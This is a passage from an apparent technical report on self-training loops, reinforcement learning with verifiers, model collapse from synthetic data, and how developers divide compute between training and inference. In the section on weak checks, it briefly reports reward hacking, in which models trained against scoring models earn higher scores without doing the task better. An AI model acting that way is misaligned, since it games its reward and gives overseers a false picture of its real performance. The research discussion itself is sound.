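Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time, using one correct method in 4% of its attempts and another in 1%. After the wrong answers are filtered out, the first method makes up 80% of the remaining answers and the second 20%. A model that learned this mixture perfectly would always solve the problem, still using the two methods in a 4:1 ratio. It would not gain a method the original model never used. On any single problem, the loop only makes existing correct answers more likely. Any further improvement has to come from generalisation, when training on some problems helps the model with others.

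### From Hex to mathematics

The loop predates its use in language models. Anthony and colleagues applied it to the board game Hex, using tree search in place of repeated sampling, and called their version expert iteration. Their final agent won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both programs ran 10,000 search iterations per move. It still won 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. Networks from late in training also comfortably beat the guided searches from earlier rounds.

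Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to language models in *STaR*. They had questions and correct answers but almost no written reasoning. The researchers prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with about ten worked examples, had it generate reasoning and an answer for each question, and trained it on the reasoning that had led to correct answers. When its answer was wrong, they gave it the correct one as a hint, asked for reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training.

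On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the trained model scored 72.5%, or 68.8% when trained without the hints. The same model scored 60.0% when the researchers trained it to answer directly. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. The smaller model writes more tokens per question, but each token takes about a thirtieth of the compute.

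In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a version of the loop called ReST-EM on larger models. Google's PaLM 2 wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data, and they restarted training from the original model in every round. Accuracy on new problems rose by 5.94 percentage points for a small version of PaLM 2 and by 6.34 for a large one.

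Singh and colleagues also trained one model on a human solution to each of about 5,000 problems, and another on a generated solution to each. The model trained on generated solutions did better, possibly because those solutions were closer to what it would already write.

Repeating the loop helped only a little on the mathematics problems. The large model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many solutions. On a set of 2,342 programming problems, a second round made the model worse on new problems while its results on the training problems kept improving. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting to the small set of problems. The loop therefore still needs new problems, even though it can generate more solutions to the ones it has.

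### Reinforcement learning as the same exchange

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also samples answers, checks them and trains on the results. What differs is how it updates the model. Zelikman and colleagues show the connection by writing the model's expected success as an objective. The direction that raises it fastest is the average, over sampled answers, of

reward × gradient of log p(answer)

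where p(answer) is the probability the model gives to the answer it wrote. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, every wrong answer drops out. What is left is ordinary training on the correct answers, which is the filter in the loop.

Most reinforcement learning also learns from the wrong answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a method that samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each a weight:

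weight = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and answers with negative weights less likely. With 16 answers, the weights work out as follows.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Weight of each correct answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | No update | No update |

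A rare success therefore changes the model a lot. The model learns nothing from questions it always or never solves, so the compute spent generating answers to them is wasted.

Singh and colleagues point out that ReST-EM generates a large batch of answers with a fixed model before training, whereas standard reinforcement learning keeps updating the model and samples from the newest version. Fresh samples reflect what the model currently gets right and wrong, but the developer has to run generation and training side by side. With both methods, the developer generates many answers during training so that users need to generate fewer later.

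DeepSeek used this method to train R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, without human-written reasoning. Fixed rules set the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program on test cases, and by checking the format. The model wrote 512 answers in each of 10,400 steps, about 5.3 million in total. Its single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, so some of the gain required more compute at inference.

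### A cheap generator or a strong one

A developer can generate the training answers with a small model or a large one. Comparisons usually gave each model the same number of attempts, which favours the large model because each of its attempts takes more compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) compared the models at equal compute instead. Gemma2-9B has a third as many parameters as Gemma2-27B, so it wrote three solutions to a problem for every one the larger model wrote.

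Besides coverage, they compared diversity (the number of distinct correct solutions per problem) and the false-positive rate (the share of accepted solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning). They then trained three models on each set of solutions for the same number of steps. The table shows the smaller generator's relative advantage over the larger one on the MATH problems.

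| | 3 solutions against 1 | 30 solutions against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% |
| Diversity | +86% | +125% |
| Accuracy of trained Gemma-7B | +6% | +5.8% |
| Accuracy of trained Gemma2-9B | +3.8% | +2% |
| Accuracy of trained Gemma2-27B | +5.8% | +4.3% |

The researchers read 50 solutions from each model and found that the smaller model's false-positive rate was 7% higher on MATH and 2% higher on the easier GSM8K problems. But models trained on its solutions made reasoning errors no more often than those trained on the larger model's solutions, according to a judge model. The greater variety of the smaller model's solutions seems to have outweighed their extra errors.

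In the larger setting, the smaller model made three times as many attempts as a model three times its size and produced 2.25 times as many distinct correct solutions. It was about three quarters as productive per attempt, but each attempt took about a third of the compute, so it was the better use of compute. When Bansal and colleagues gave both models one attempt per problem, the larger model's solutions were the better training data.

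The last row of the table matters most to a developer at the frontier, who has no stronger teacher. Gemma2-27B learned more from a weaker model's solutions than from its own, but the gains were small and the two models were not far apart in strength. On programming problems, Bansal and colleagues found that the advantage of using the weaker model's solutions depended on the setting.

A second comparison used two Google models of unknown size, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and matched them by price. Pro cost 35 times as much per token, so Flash generated 35 solutions for each of Pro's. The three models trained on these solutions were 10.9% to 31.6% more accurate, in relative terms, with Flash's solutions than with Pro's. Using only five Flash solutions for each of Pro's, at about 15% of the price, also gave better results than using Pro's. Prices include profit margins and may not reflect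 compute, so this is better evidence about what a developer would pay than about the trade-off in compute.

### Copying a reasoning model into a smaller one

A small model can also learn from the output of a much larger reasoning model. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, so DeepSeek made a second reasoning model, R1, starting again from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The company trained it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It sampled answers from the resulting model, trained on the good ones together with other text, and finished with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then trained several small models on reasoning that the large model had written, so they benefit from its reinforcement learning without repeating it.

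*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of distillation with reinforcement learning on the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than the original at every number of attempts tested. Versions trained by reinforcement learning did better than their originals only when given few attempts.

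Distillation had an advantage that a frontier developer cannot reproduce. The teacher was trained from a model with 671 billion parameters, nearly a hundred times as many as the student, and its pre-training used far more compute. The comparison is good evidence that a small model can learn more from a larger teacher than from its own successful attempts, but it does not show where the largest model could get the same benefit.

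### New ability, or the same ability with fewer attempts?

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before. They compared models' pass@k on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after training. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9% higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

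Further training widened the split. In one run, success with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell. The trained models solved some problems almost every time but never solved others that the original had occasionally got right. This is partly because training makes a model's answers less varied. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output to match the original's, the gap shrank but did not close.

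Lucky guesses could produce a similar pattern in mathematics, where only the final answer is checked. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test. The evidence is weaker for the finding that the original model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions, because it comes from answers to two problems.

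If Yue and colleagues are right, this kind of training converts inference compute into training compute. Suppose the original model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. A user with a verifier needs 14 attempts for an even chance of a solution. If training raises the rate to 50%, one attempt gives the same chance. The developer runs the extra attempts once, during training, so the user doesn't have to. The user doesn't need the verifier either, because the model has already been trained on its judgements. That may be the larger benefit, since users seldom have a way to check the answers.

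In tests by Yue and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning still could not achieve in one attempt most of what the original model could achieve with many. The tests compared six reinforcement learning algorithms by the gap between the trained model's success rate with one attempt and the original model's with 256. On new problems of the same kind as the training problems, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 percentage points for all six algorithms.

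With ReST-EM, by contrast, the large PaLM 2 model solved more problems after training than before, at every number of attempts that Singh and colleagues tested. The advantage was usually greatest at one attempt, though, so the original model might have overtaken the trained one with more attempts. ReST-EM may also have preserved variety in the model's answers by limiting solutions to ten per problem and restarting from the original model in each round.

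*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger challenge, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would change their result. One of the programming models they tested had trained for 832 steps, while ProRL's run lasted about 2,000. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which sets the order of the training problems, can also expand what a model can solve.

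In the addition experiment in *STaR*, learning to solve easy problems made slightly harder ones solvable, and the solutions to those became training data for the next round. GPT-J began with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. Without hints, it generally did poorly on sums of one length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. With hints, its accuracy over sums of one to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds. In a further run with longer sums, it solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had never trained on those lengths.

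Few tasks are as regular as addition, where one short procedure works for every length, and GPT-J was given worked examples of up to five digits. Still, the experiment shows why pass@k for the original model is not a strict ceiling on what the trained model can solve. If the model never generates a correct solution to a problem, the loop has none to train on, but the model can learn a method from other problems and apply it to that one. Expert iteration in Hex is a clearer example, since late networks beat early searches.

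For the mathematics and programming models that Yue and colleagues tested, the evidence favours conversion over new ability. These models were trained on a fixed set of problems and answered each in a single response. The case for new ability is stronger when training continues for much longer, moves gradually to harder problems, or takes place in an environment that responds to the model's actions. Yue and colleagues propose continued scaling and interaction over several turns as ways past the limit they found. A decisive test would compare pass@k before and after such training, with thousands of attempts at problems that cannot be solved by guessing.

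### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far this training can go. In more than 400,000 hours of GPU time, they trained language models on mathematics problems with different methods and fitted the success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

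R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the training compute and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For example, if B = 1, a run with twice C_mid achieves 67% of the possible gain and a run with ten times C_mid achieves 91%. Another tenfold increase would add only 8 percentage points.

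Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training method. For example, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, because the software that generated answers and the software that trained on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. The order of the training problems mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. This is some evidence against a curriculum having large benefits, although the researchers measured average success rather than the range of problems a model could solve.

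Each curve describes one model and one set of problems. A larger model has a higher ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, reports that a mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. That figure excludes the extra compute needed to pre-train the larger model. Reinforcement learning therefore complements pre-training more than it replaces it, and a developer who has reached the ceiling needs a better starting model, a better method or new problems.

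Ord objects that long answers yield little information per unit of compute, because a right-or-wrong check supplies at most one bit however long the answer is. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a model of Chinchilla's quality has a loss about 0.16 nats per token above the floor, or 0.23 bits. So 10,000 tokens of human text contain roughly 2,300 bits that the model could still learn to predict, while checking a 10,000-token answer supplies at most one. Compute per token is similar, at about 6N FLOP for human text and 8N when the model also has to generate the text.

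Over R1-Zero's whole training, the correctness checks supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information, less than a megabyte. Yet accuracy on AIME rose fivefold, and Khatri and colleagues put the compute at only 3.75% of what pre-training had used. So a small amount of information can improve a model greatly when it concerns exactly the behaviour the developer wants. So little information could more plausibly select among methods a model already has than teach it a large body of new knowledge, which fits the conversion account.

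The objection becomes more serious as tasks grow longer. If a model works for hours on a software project and the developer learns only that the result failed, the same single bit takes far more compute to obtain and doesn't show which step went wrong. Checking intermediate steps would give more information, but those checks are harder to make reliable.

### When the check is weak or missing

The method depends on the verifier, and a small error rate does the most damage on hard problems. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones.

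| Model's true success rate | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |

Sampling more answers does not reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the resulting training data, this share is highest for the hardest problems, which are also the ones a model has most to learn from.

A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, so some of the accepted reasoning will be unsound. If a model reasons correctly on 30% of questions and guesses on the rest, about 68% of the accepted reasoning is sound when there are five choices, but only 46% when there are two. Zelikman and colleagues report that yes-or-no questions produce many poor lines of reasoning for this reason. They also made the model's output more random to get more correct answers, but more of those answers came from bad reasoning, which made the resulting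 models worse. The loop can begin only if the model already gets some answers right. GPT-2, a much weaker model, could not get started even on addition.

A trained scoring model can replace a fixed rule, but a model trained against it with reinforcement learning tends to learn to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek avoided scoring models for R1-Zero's reasoning because large-scale training led to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher scores without doing the task better. It needed them for R1 because the helpfulness of general advice can't be checked with a fixed rule. It used their preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer use could also lead to reward hacking.

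Bansal and colleagues also tested training on solutions that had not been checked against an answer key. More than 65% of the Gemma models' MATH solutions were wrong, and filtering them with a language model as a judge reduced this to about 25%. With or without that filtering, the larger Gemma model's solutions were slightly better training data than the smaller one's, the reverse of the result with an answer key. The smaller model's advantage had depended on reliably discarding its wrong solutions. With the Gemini models, the cheaper model's solutions were still better training data. But for two of the three trained models, five unfiltered solutions per problem gave better results than 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong answers.

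Training with a right-or-wrong check can also neglect qualities that the check does not measure. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes *STaR* as often greatly worsening calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The filter rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the model had good grounds for it.

Much of what people want from language models can't be checked quickly or reliably. A developer can check a proof or a program in seconds, but may wait years to learn whether business advice was sound, and readers disagree about what makes a good essay. Bansal and colleagues trained models on unfiltered responses to instructions such as a request for a poem. Training on 35 responses per instruction from the cheaper Gemini model worked better than training on one from the more expensive model, for the same price. They tested how well the trained models followed explicit instructions,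 which software can check, but this doesn't measure whether the poems were good.

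## When training on model output makes models worse

Training models on the output of earlier models can lead to model collapse. Researchers use the name for several effects, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports at least eight definitions in use. Three of them matter most for training data:

- **Loss of rare cases.** The model stops producing uncommon words, facts or styles that were in the human text.
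- **Growing error.** Each generation of models predicts human text worse than the one before, without limit.
- **Worse scaling.** Extra training data lowers the error more slowly than human data would, or stops lowering it at all.

*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that the same result can count as collapse under one definition but not another.

### A bell curve that narrows

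Suppose human data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. A researcher draws 100 samples and fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The researcher then draws 100 new samples from the fitted distribution, fits a new distribution to those, and keeps repeating the process.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average too small by a factor of 1 − 1/100. After t generations with n samples each,

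expected variance = (1 − 1/n)^t

With 100 samples, this is 0.99 after one generation and 0.37 after 100 generations. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation over that time.

The average understates the damage, because a few runs with a large variance pull it up. A typical run ends with a variance of about 0.13. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 0.36. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves it 1% lower. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that even with the unbiased estimate the variance eventually goes to zero with probability 1.

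Model collapse is slow when each generation has many samples. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the standard deviation reaches zero after roughly n generations, where n is the number of samples per generation. With a million samples per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations would still be 99.99% of the original. The paper also finds that the time it takes for a word to disappear is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word expected to appear once in the next dataset has a 37% chance of not appearing, and a model trained only on that dataset cannot recover it.

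### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's 125-million-parameter OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each 64-token block of the training text, the model then generated the next 64 tokens, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and continued the process for nine generations.

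The measure was perplexity on human text, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original text and trained for ten passes instead of five, the model got only slightly worse.

Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned the highest probabilities, and lost rare human text. They also introduced errors, producing some text that the first model would never have written. For example, given a passage about church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

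Generating the text with beam search probably made the loss of variety worse, because beam search looks for highly probable continuations and so removes rare text even from a perfect model's output. Discarding all the human text is also extreme when a developer can keep the original files.

### Adding instead of replacing

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training on model output alone with training on it alongside all the earlier data. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple stories. In each generation, the newest model wrote a dataset of the same size. When each new dataset replaced the previous one, loss on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next. When they kept the original stories and all the generated ones, the loss stayed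 level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was not human text.

Because a larger dataset also means more training, a control experiment used a dataset that grew just as fast but contained only synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original data mattered.

They then proved a bound for linear regression, where a model learns a weighted sum of d inputs from T noisy examples. Each later model learns from labels that earlier models generated, with fresh noise of variance σ². The error after n generations is

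replacing: C·n

adding: C·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds C·π²/6

where C = σ²d/(T − d − 1) is the error of the first model, trained on real data. The noise added in generation i affects only a fraction 1/i of the accumulated data, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². The table gives the error as a multiple of C.

| Generation | Replacing the data | Growing synthetic data only | Adding to the real data |
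|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

Bounded error is a weak guarantee for a developer who is short of data. The tenth model in the last column trains on ten times as many examples as the first and has 55% more error. Ten times as many real examples would have cut the error to about a tenth. Adding data prevents collapse in the sense of error growing without limit, but in this setting training on the synthetic examples wastes compute.

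Rare cases can also disappear when the error rises only slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces. Even with accumulated data, the error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### Scaling that stalls

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, studied how losing rare cases changes how much additional data helps. In their simplest model, text consists of facts, and the i-th most common fact appears with probability proportional to i^(−β). The learner knows every fact it has seen at least once. After training on T samples of human text, its error falls as T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. With β = 1.5, eight times as much text halves the error.

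Now let the learner train on T samples from a generator that saw only T₀ samples of human text. After n generations of generators, each trained on T₀ samples from the one before, the error is, up to constant factors,

T^(−c) + n·T₀^(−c)

More generated text shrinks only the first term. The second remains because the generator cannot supply facts that it never saw.

Generation settings can worsen the exponent too. Many operators lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. With β = 1.5 and a temperature of 0.9, the formula for this case gives an exponent of 0.30 instead of 0.33, so halving the error takes ten times as much text instead of eight.

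Dohmatob and colleagues saw a similar decline when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia text over several generations. Mixing in 2% of the original text greatly reduced the decline. In their theory, a mixture like this eventually lets the model improve again, but its error then depends only on the amount of human text. At a 2% share, the developer would need 50 times as much text in total to reach the same error as with human text alone.

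A second paper makes a stronger claim. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. For linear regression with many more examples than inputs, they find

error ≈ σ²·d/n + p²·c²

Here n is the total number of examples, p is the fraction that are synthetic, and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. Only the first term shrinks as n grows.

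How much this floor matters depends on the share of synthetic data. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1% synthetic share gives a floor of 0.0001, which equals the first term only when there are 10,000 examples per input. A 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which matters from about 100 examples per input, and a 50% share gives 0.25, which matters from about four. A very small share of synthetic data therefore causes collapse by this definition, but few developers would notice the effect.

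The result also assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, that the synthetic data remain wrong in the same way, and that nobody selects the better examples. Rewrites that cover material missing from the human text break the second assumption, which may be why mixtures containing about one-third rewrites could lower the loss. In an experiment with GPT-2 models on simple stories, adding synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. Dohmatob and colleagues expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

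Their theory is compatible with the bound for accumulated data. As synthetic examples accumulate, their share approaches 100%, but the mismatch c² is only the generator's own error, which is small if the generator was trained on enough real data. The total error then stays bounded but stops falling, which Dohmatob and colleagues call collapse and Gerstgrasser and colleagues call avoiding collapse.

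### Buying a way out with a verifier

Neither theory lets the developer throw away bad examples. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, added that step. In their main theorem, a generator labels examples as one of two classes and gets a share p wrong. A verifier keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept examples becomes perfect if

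p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if p is above this value. The threshold is the point at which the kept examples contain as many wrong labels as correct ones. Without a verifier it is 50%. A verifier that keeps every correct label and a quarter of the wrong ones raises it to 80%.

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on finding the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, a task with exact answers that software can calculate directly. They trained a transformer on 200,000 examples and had it answer new problems. A second model, trained on 10 million of those answers without any checking, did worse than the first. Training only on answers within 1% of the truth nearly doubled accuracy. Even when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers, the new model matched the first.

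The model could not do this selection itself. When it wrote 50 candidate answers to each problem, at least one was within 1% of the correct answer for 60.4% of problems. The candidate it rated most probable was that close for only 19.2% of problems, slightly fewer than when it made a single attempt.

Selection also worked for news summaries, which can't be checked exactly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on an eighth of a dataset of human summaries, had it summarise all the articles, and kept the eighth of its output that best matched the human versions. A model trained on this selection beat one trained on all the human summaries. But making the selection required all those human summaries, so the method did not reduce the amount of human text needed.

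More realistic verifiers gave mixed results. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2, but it was hardly better than random at choosing among Llama 2's summaries. Selecting the summaries to which Llama 2 assigned the highest probability worked better and produced a model that outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that this method favours examples that are easy to learn, and that the additional articles supplied new information.

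Using a model as the verifier adds inference compute. If the generator has M parameters, the verifier has V, and a is the share of output the developer keeps, each kept token takes about (2M + 2V)/a FLOP to generate and check. If both models are the same size as the N-parameter model being trained, keeping an eighth of the output takes 32N FLOP per kept token. Training adds 6N, for a total of 38N, compared with 8N for unfiltered output. Selecting by the generator's own probabilities instead lowers the total to about 22N, because the generator already calculates them as it writes. These figures leave out the compute for reading the articles.

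A developer can therefore avoid collapse by using more inference compute, but this may fail if the verifier is poor. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that, for linear regression, the benefit of verification depends on the verifier's bias, how strictly it selects and the number of synthetic samples. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that biased selection can speed up collapse. For example, a verifier that always selects conventional prose would remove the rare cases the developer needs to keep.

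### How much human data is enough

Later work has not established a safe share of human data. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the output of diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, stays stable when 90% of each generation's data is fresh. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a geometric analysis that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed shares are not enough. The good results with 2% and 10% came from a few generations of fine-tuning, so they do not contradict this.

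According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions, and stability also depends on how good the first model is. Most of these results concern simple statistical models or small networks, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of when a large language model would be affected.

### Model-written text on the web

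Developers who generate synthetic data know which text is synthetic, so they can keep the human originals, limit the synthetic share, check the output and discard bad batches. But model-written text on the web is usually unlabeled, so developers who collect web pages may train on it without knowing how much there is or which model wrote it.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that 22.9–24.4% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share is growing faster than before. Old human text remains available in earlier crawls, so this growth mainly makes new human text harder to find. Shumailov and colleagues expect this to favour developers who collected their data early.

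These pages differ from the raw output in collapse experiments because people choose which answers to publish and often edit them. This acts as a rough filter, although spam sites may neither select nor edit.

An imperfect detector can still help. Suppose 24% of a collection is synthetic, and a detector removes four fifths of the synthetic text and no human text. The synthetic share falls to about 6%. The floor in *Strong Model Collapse* depends on the square of that share, so the floor falls to about a sixteenth of its previous value. Running a 1-billion-parameter detector over the collection would take about 0.5% as much compute as training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text.

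A detector's mistakes could matter more than the compute it uses. If it wrongly flags 5% of human pages, filtering removes 5% of the human text, which the developer may be unable to replace. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that the earlier studies of collapse it reviews give no procedure for telling whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated.

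## How developers divide their compute, and what that implies for forecasts

A developer has to divide its hardware between training models and running them. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* starts from a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At the time, developers were training models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. A training token takes three times as much compute as a generated one, so training such a model took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. Training and a year of inference therefore used similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI argues that we should expect a roughly even split from a developer that can trade one kind of compute for the other and wants to minimize the total.

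### The cheapest split

Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can maintain the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute by using ten times as much for training. Increasing training compute to 10 units would then reduce inference compute to 10, and the total would fall from 101 units to 20.

More generally, if b OOM of training replaces a OOM of inference, the cheapest split puts a share of a/(a + b) into training. To prove it, let T and I be the cheapest amounts of training and inference compute. Moving a distance t along the curve of equal performance changes the total to

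T·10^(−bt) + I·10^(at)

This is lowest at t = 0, so its slope there is zero. That gives aI = bT, and therefore T/(T + I) = a/(a + b).

I is the total inference compute across all users. An exchange rate measured per answer still applies to this total, because the number of answers multiplies inference compute by the same factor before and after the trade.

Jones's rate for Hex, 1 OOM of training for 1.2 of inference, implies that 55% of compute should go to training. The rate that Ruiloba Portilla reports for recent models, 1 for 1.4, gives 58%, and Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, 1 for 0.5, gives 33%. One budget should be ten times the other only if the rate is 10 to 1. Epoch AI sees no support for such a rate in the measurements that Villalobos and Atkinson collected. But they counted only the part of each curve where the rate was better than 6 to 1, which limits the training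 share to between 14% and 86%, so some of the evidence for similar budgets comes from this cut-off.

Small errors in the split waste little compute. In one of Epoch AI's examples, one order of magnitude more training compute replaces two orders of magnitude of inference compute, so two thirds of compute should go to training. A developer who divides 300 units equally could get the same performance from about 283 units with that split.

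### Testing the premises

The rule depends only on the exchange rate near the developer's actual choice, but that rate changes along the curve. For example, a developer might overtrain a smaller model to match Chinchilla's quality. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, the best model for serving 9.4 trillion tokens has 35 billion parameters, and training takes 54% of its lifetime compute. For 360 trillion served tokens, the best model has 17.5 billion parameters, and training takes 20%. At that size, saving another 1% of inference compute takes about 4% more training compute, because the model is approaching the size below which no amount of training text would be enough to match Chinchilla.

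Epoch AI thinks the most likely way for its conclusion to fail is that developers use up every known method of saving inference compute and inference still dominates. A shortage of text makes this more likely, because a developer who can't find more text can't overtrain, so growth in demand mostly adds to inference compute.

The rule also depends on developers knowing how much people will use a model. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. Suppose a developer plans for 100 units of training compute and 100 of inference at a one-to-one exchange rate, and use turns out to be 3.5 times as high as planned. The developer then uses 100 + 350 = 450 units. With perfect foresight, it would have used 187 for each, or 374 in total, so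 the error adds 20% to total compute. If use were ten times as high as planned, the error would add 74%.

When hardware costs per FLOP differ between training and inference, the rule applies to money instead of FLOPs. For example, if a FLOP of inference costs ten times as much as a FLOP of training, then at a one-to-one exchange rate the developer should spend the same amount of money on each, which buys a tenth as many FLOPs for inference.

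The cost difference is also changing. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures put annual growth at 4.6-fold for the capacity to run AI agents and 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Together they imply that each unit of nominal compute could do about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. The first figure uses a new index that, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOPs per second. Both figures measure only what the chips can do, so they don't show how developers divide them.

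### Generating data as a third use

Making synthetic data is a third use of compute, besides training models and serving users. It requires inference, as serving users does, but the output goes into a training set. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) count this work as research and development (R&D), along with experiments, unreleased models and the final training runs of released ones.

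Counting data generation as training can greatly change the apparent split between training and inference. Suppose a company reports spending half its compute on training and half on serving users, and trains only on rewrites made by a model of equal size. Generation then accounts for 4N of every 10N FLOP in the training half, so 70% of the company's compute goes to running finished models. If the company instead trains on generated answers that have passed a check, and only 5% pass, the figure is about 93%.

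Reinforcement learning makes the division harder still, because a training run alternates between generating answers and updating the model. Since so much of this training is inference, Denain and Wu assume that chips do less work per hour than in pre-training, so the same money buys fewer FLOPs.

Training the generator also took compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the question of whether a small model's training compute should include that of a larger model that generated its data. If it should, the larger model's training compute would be counted in the total of every small model trained on its output.

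### What developers spend

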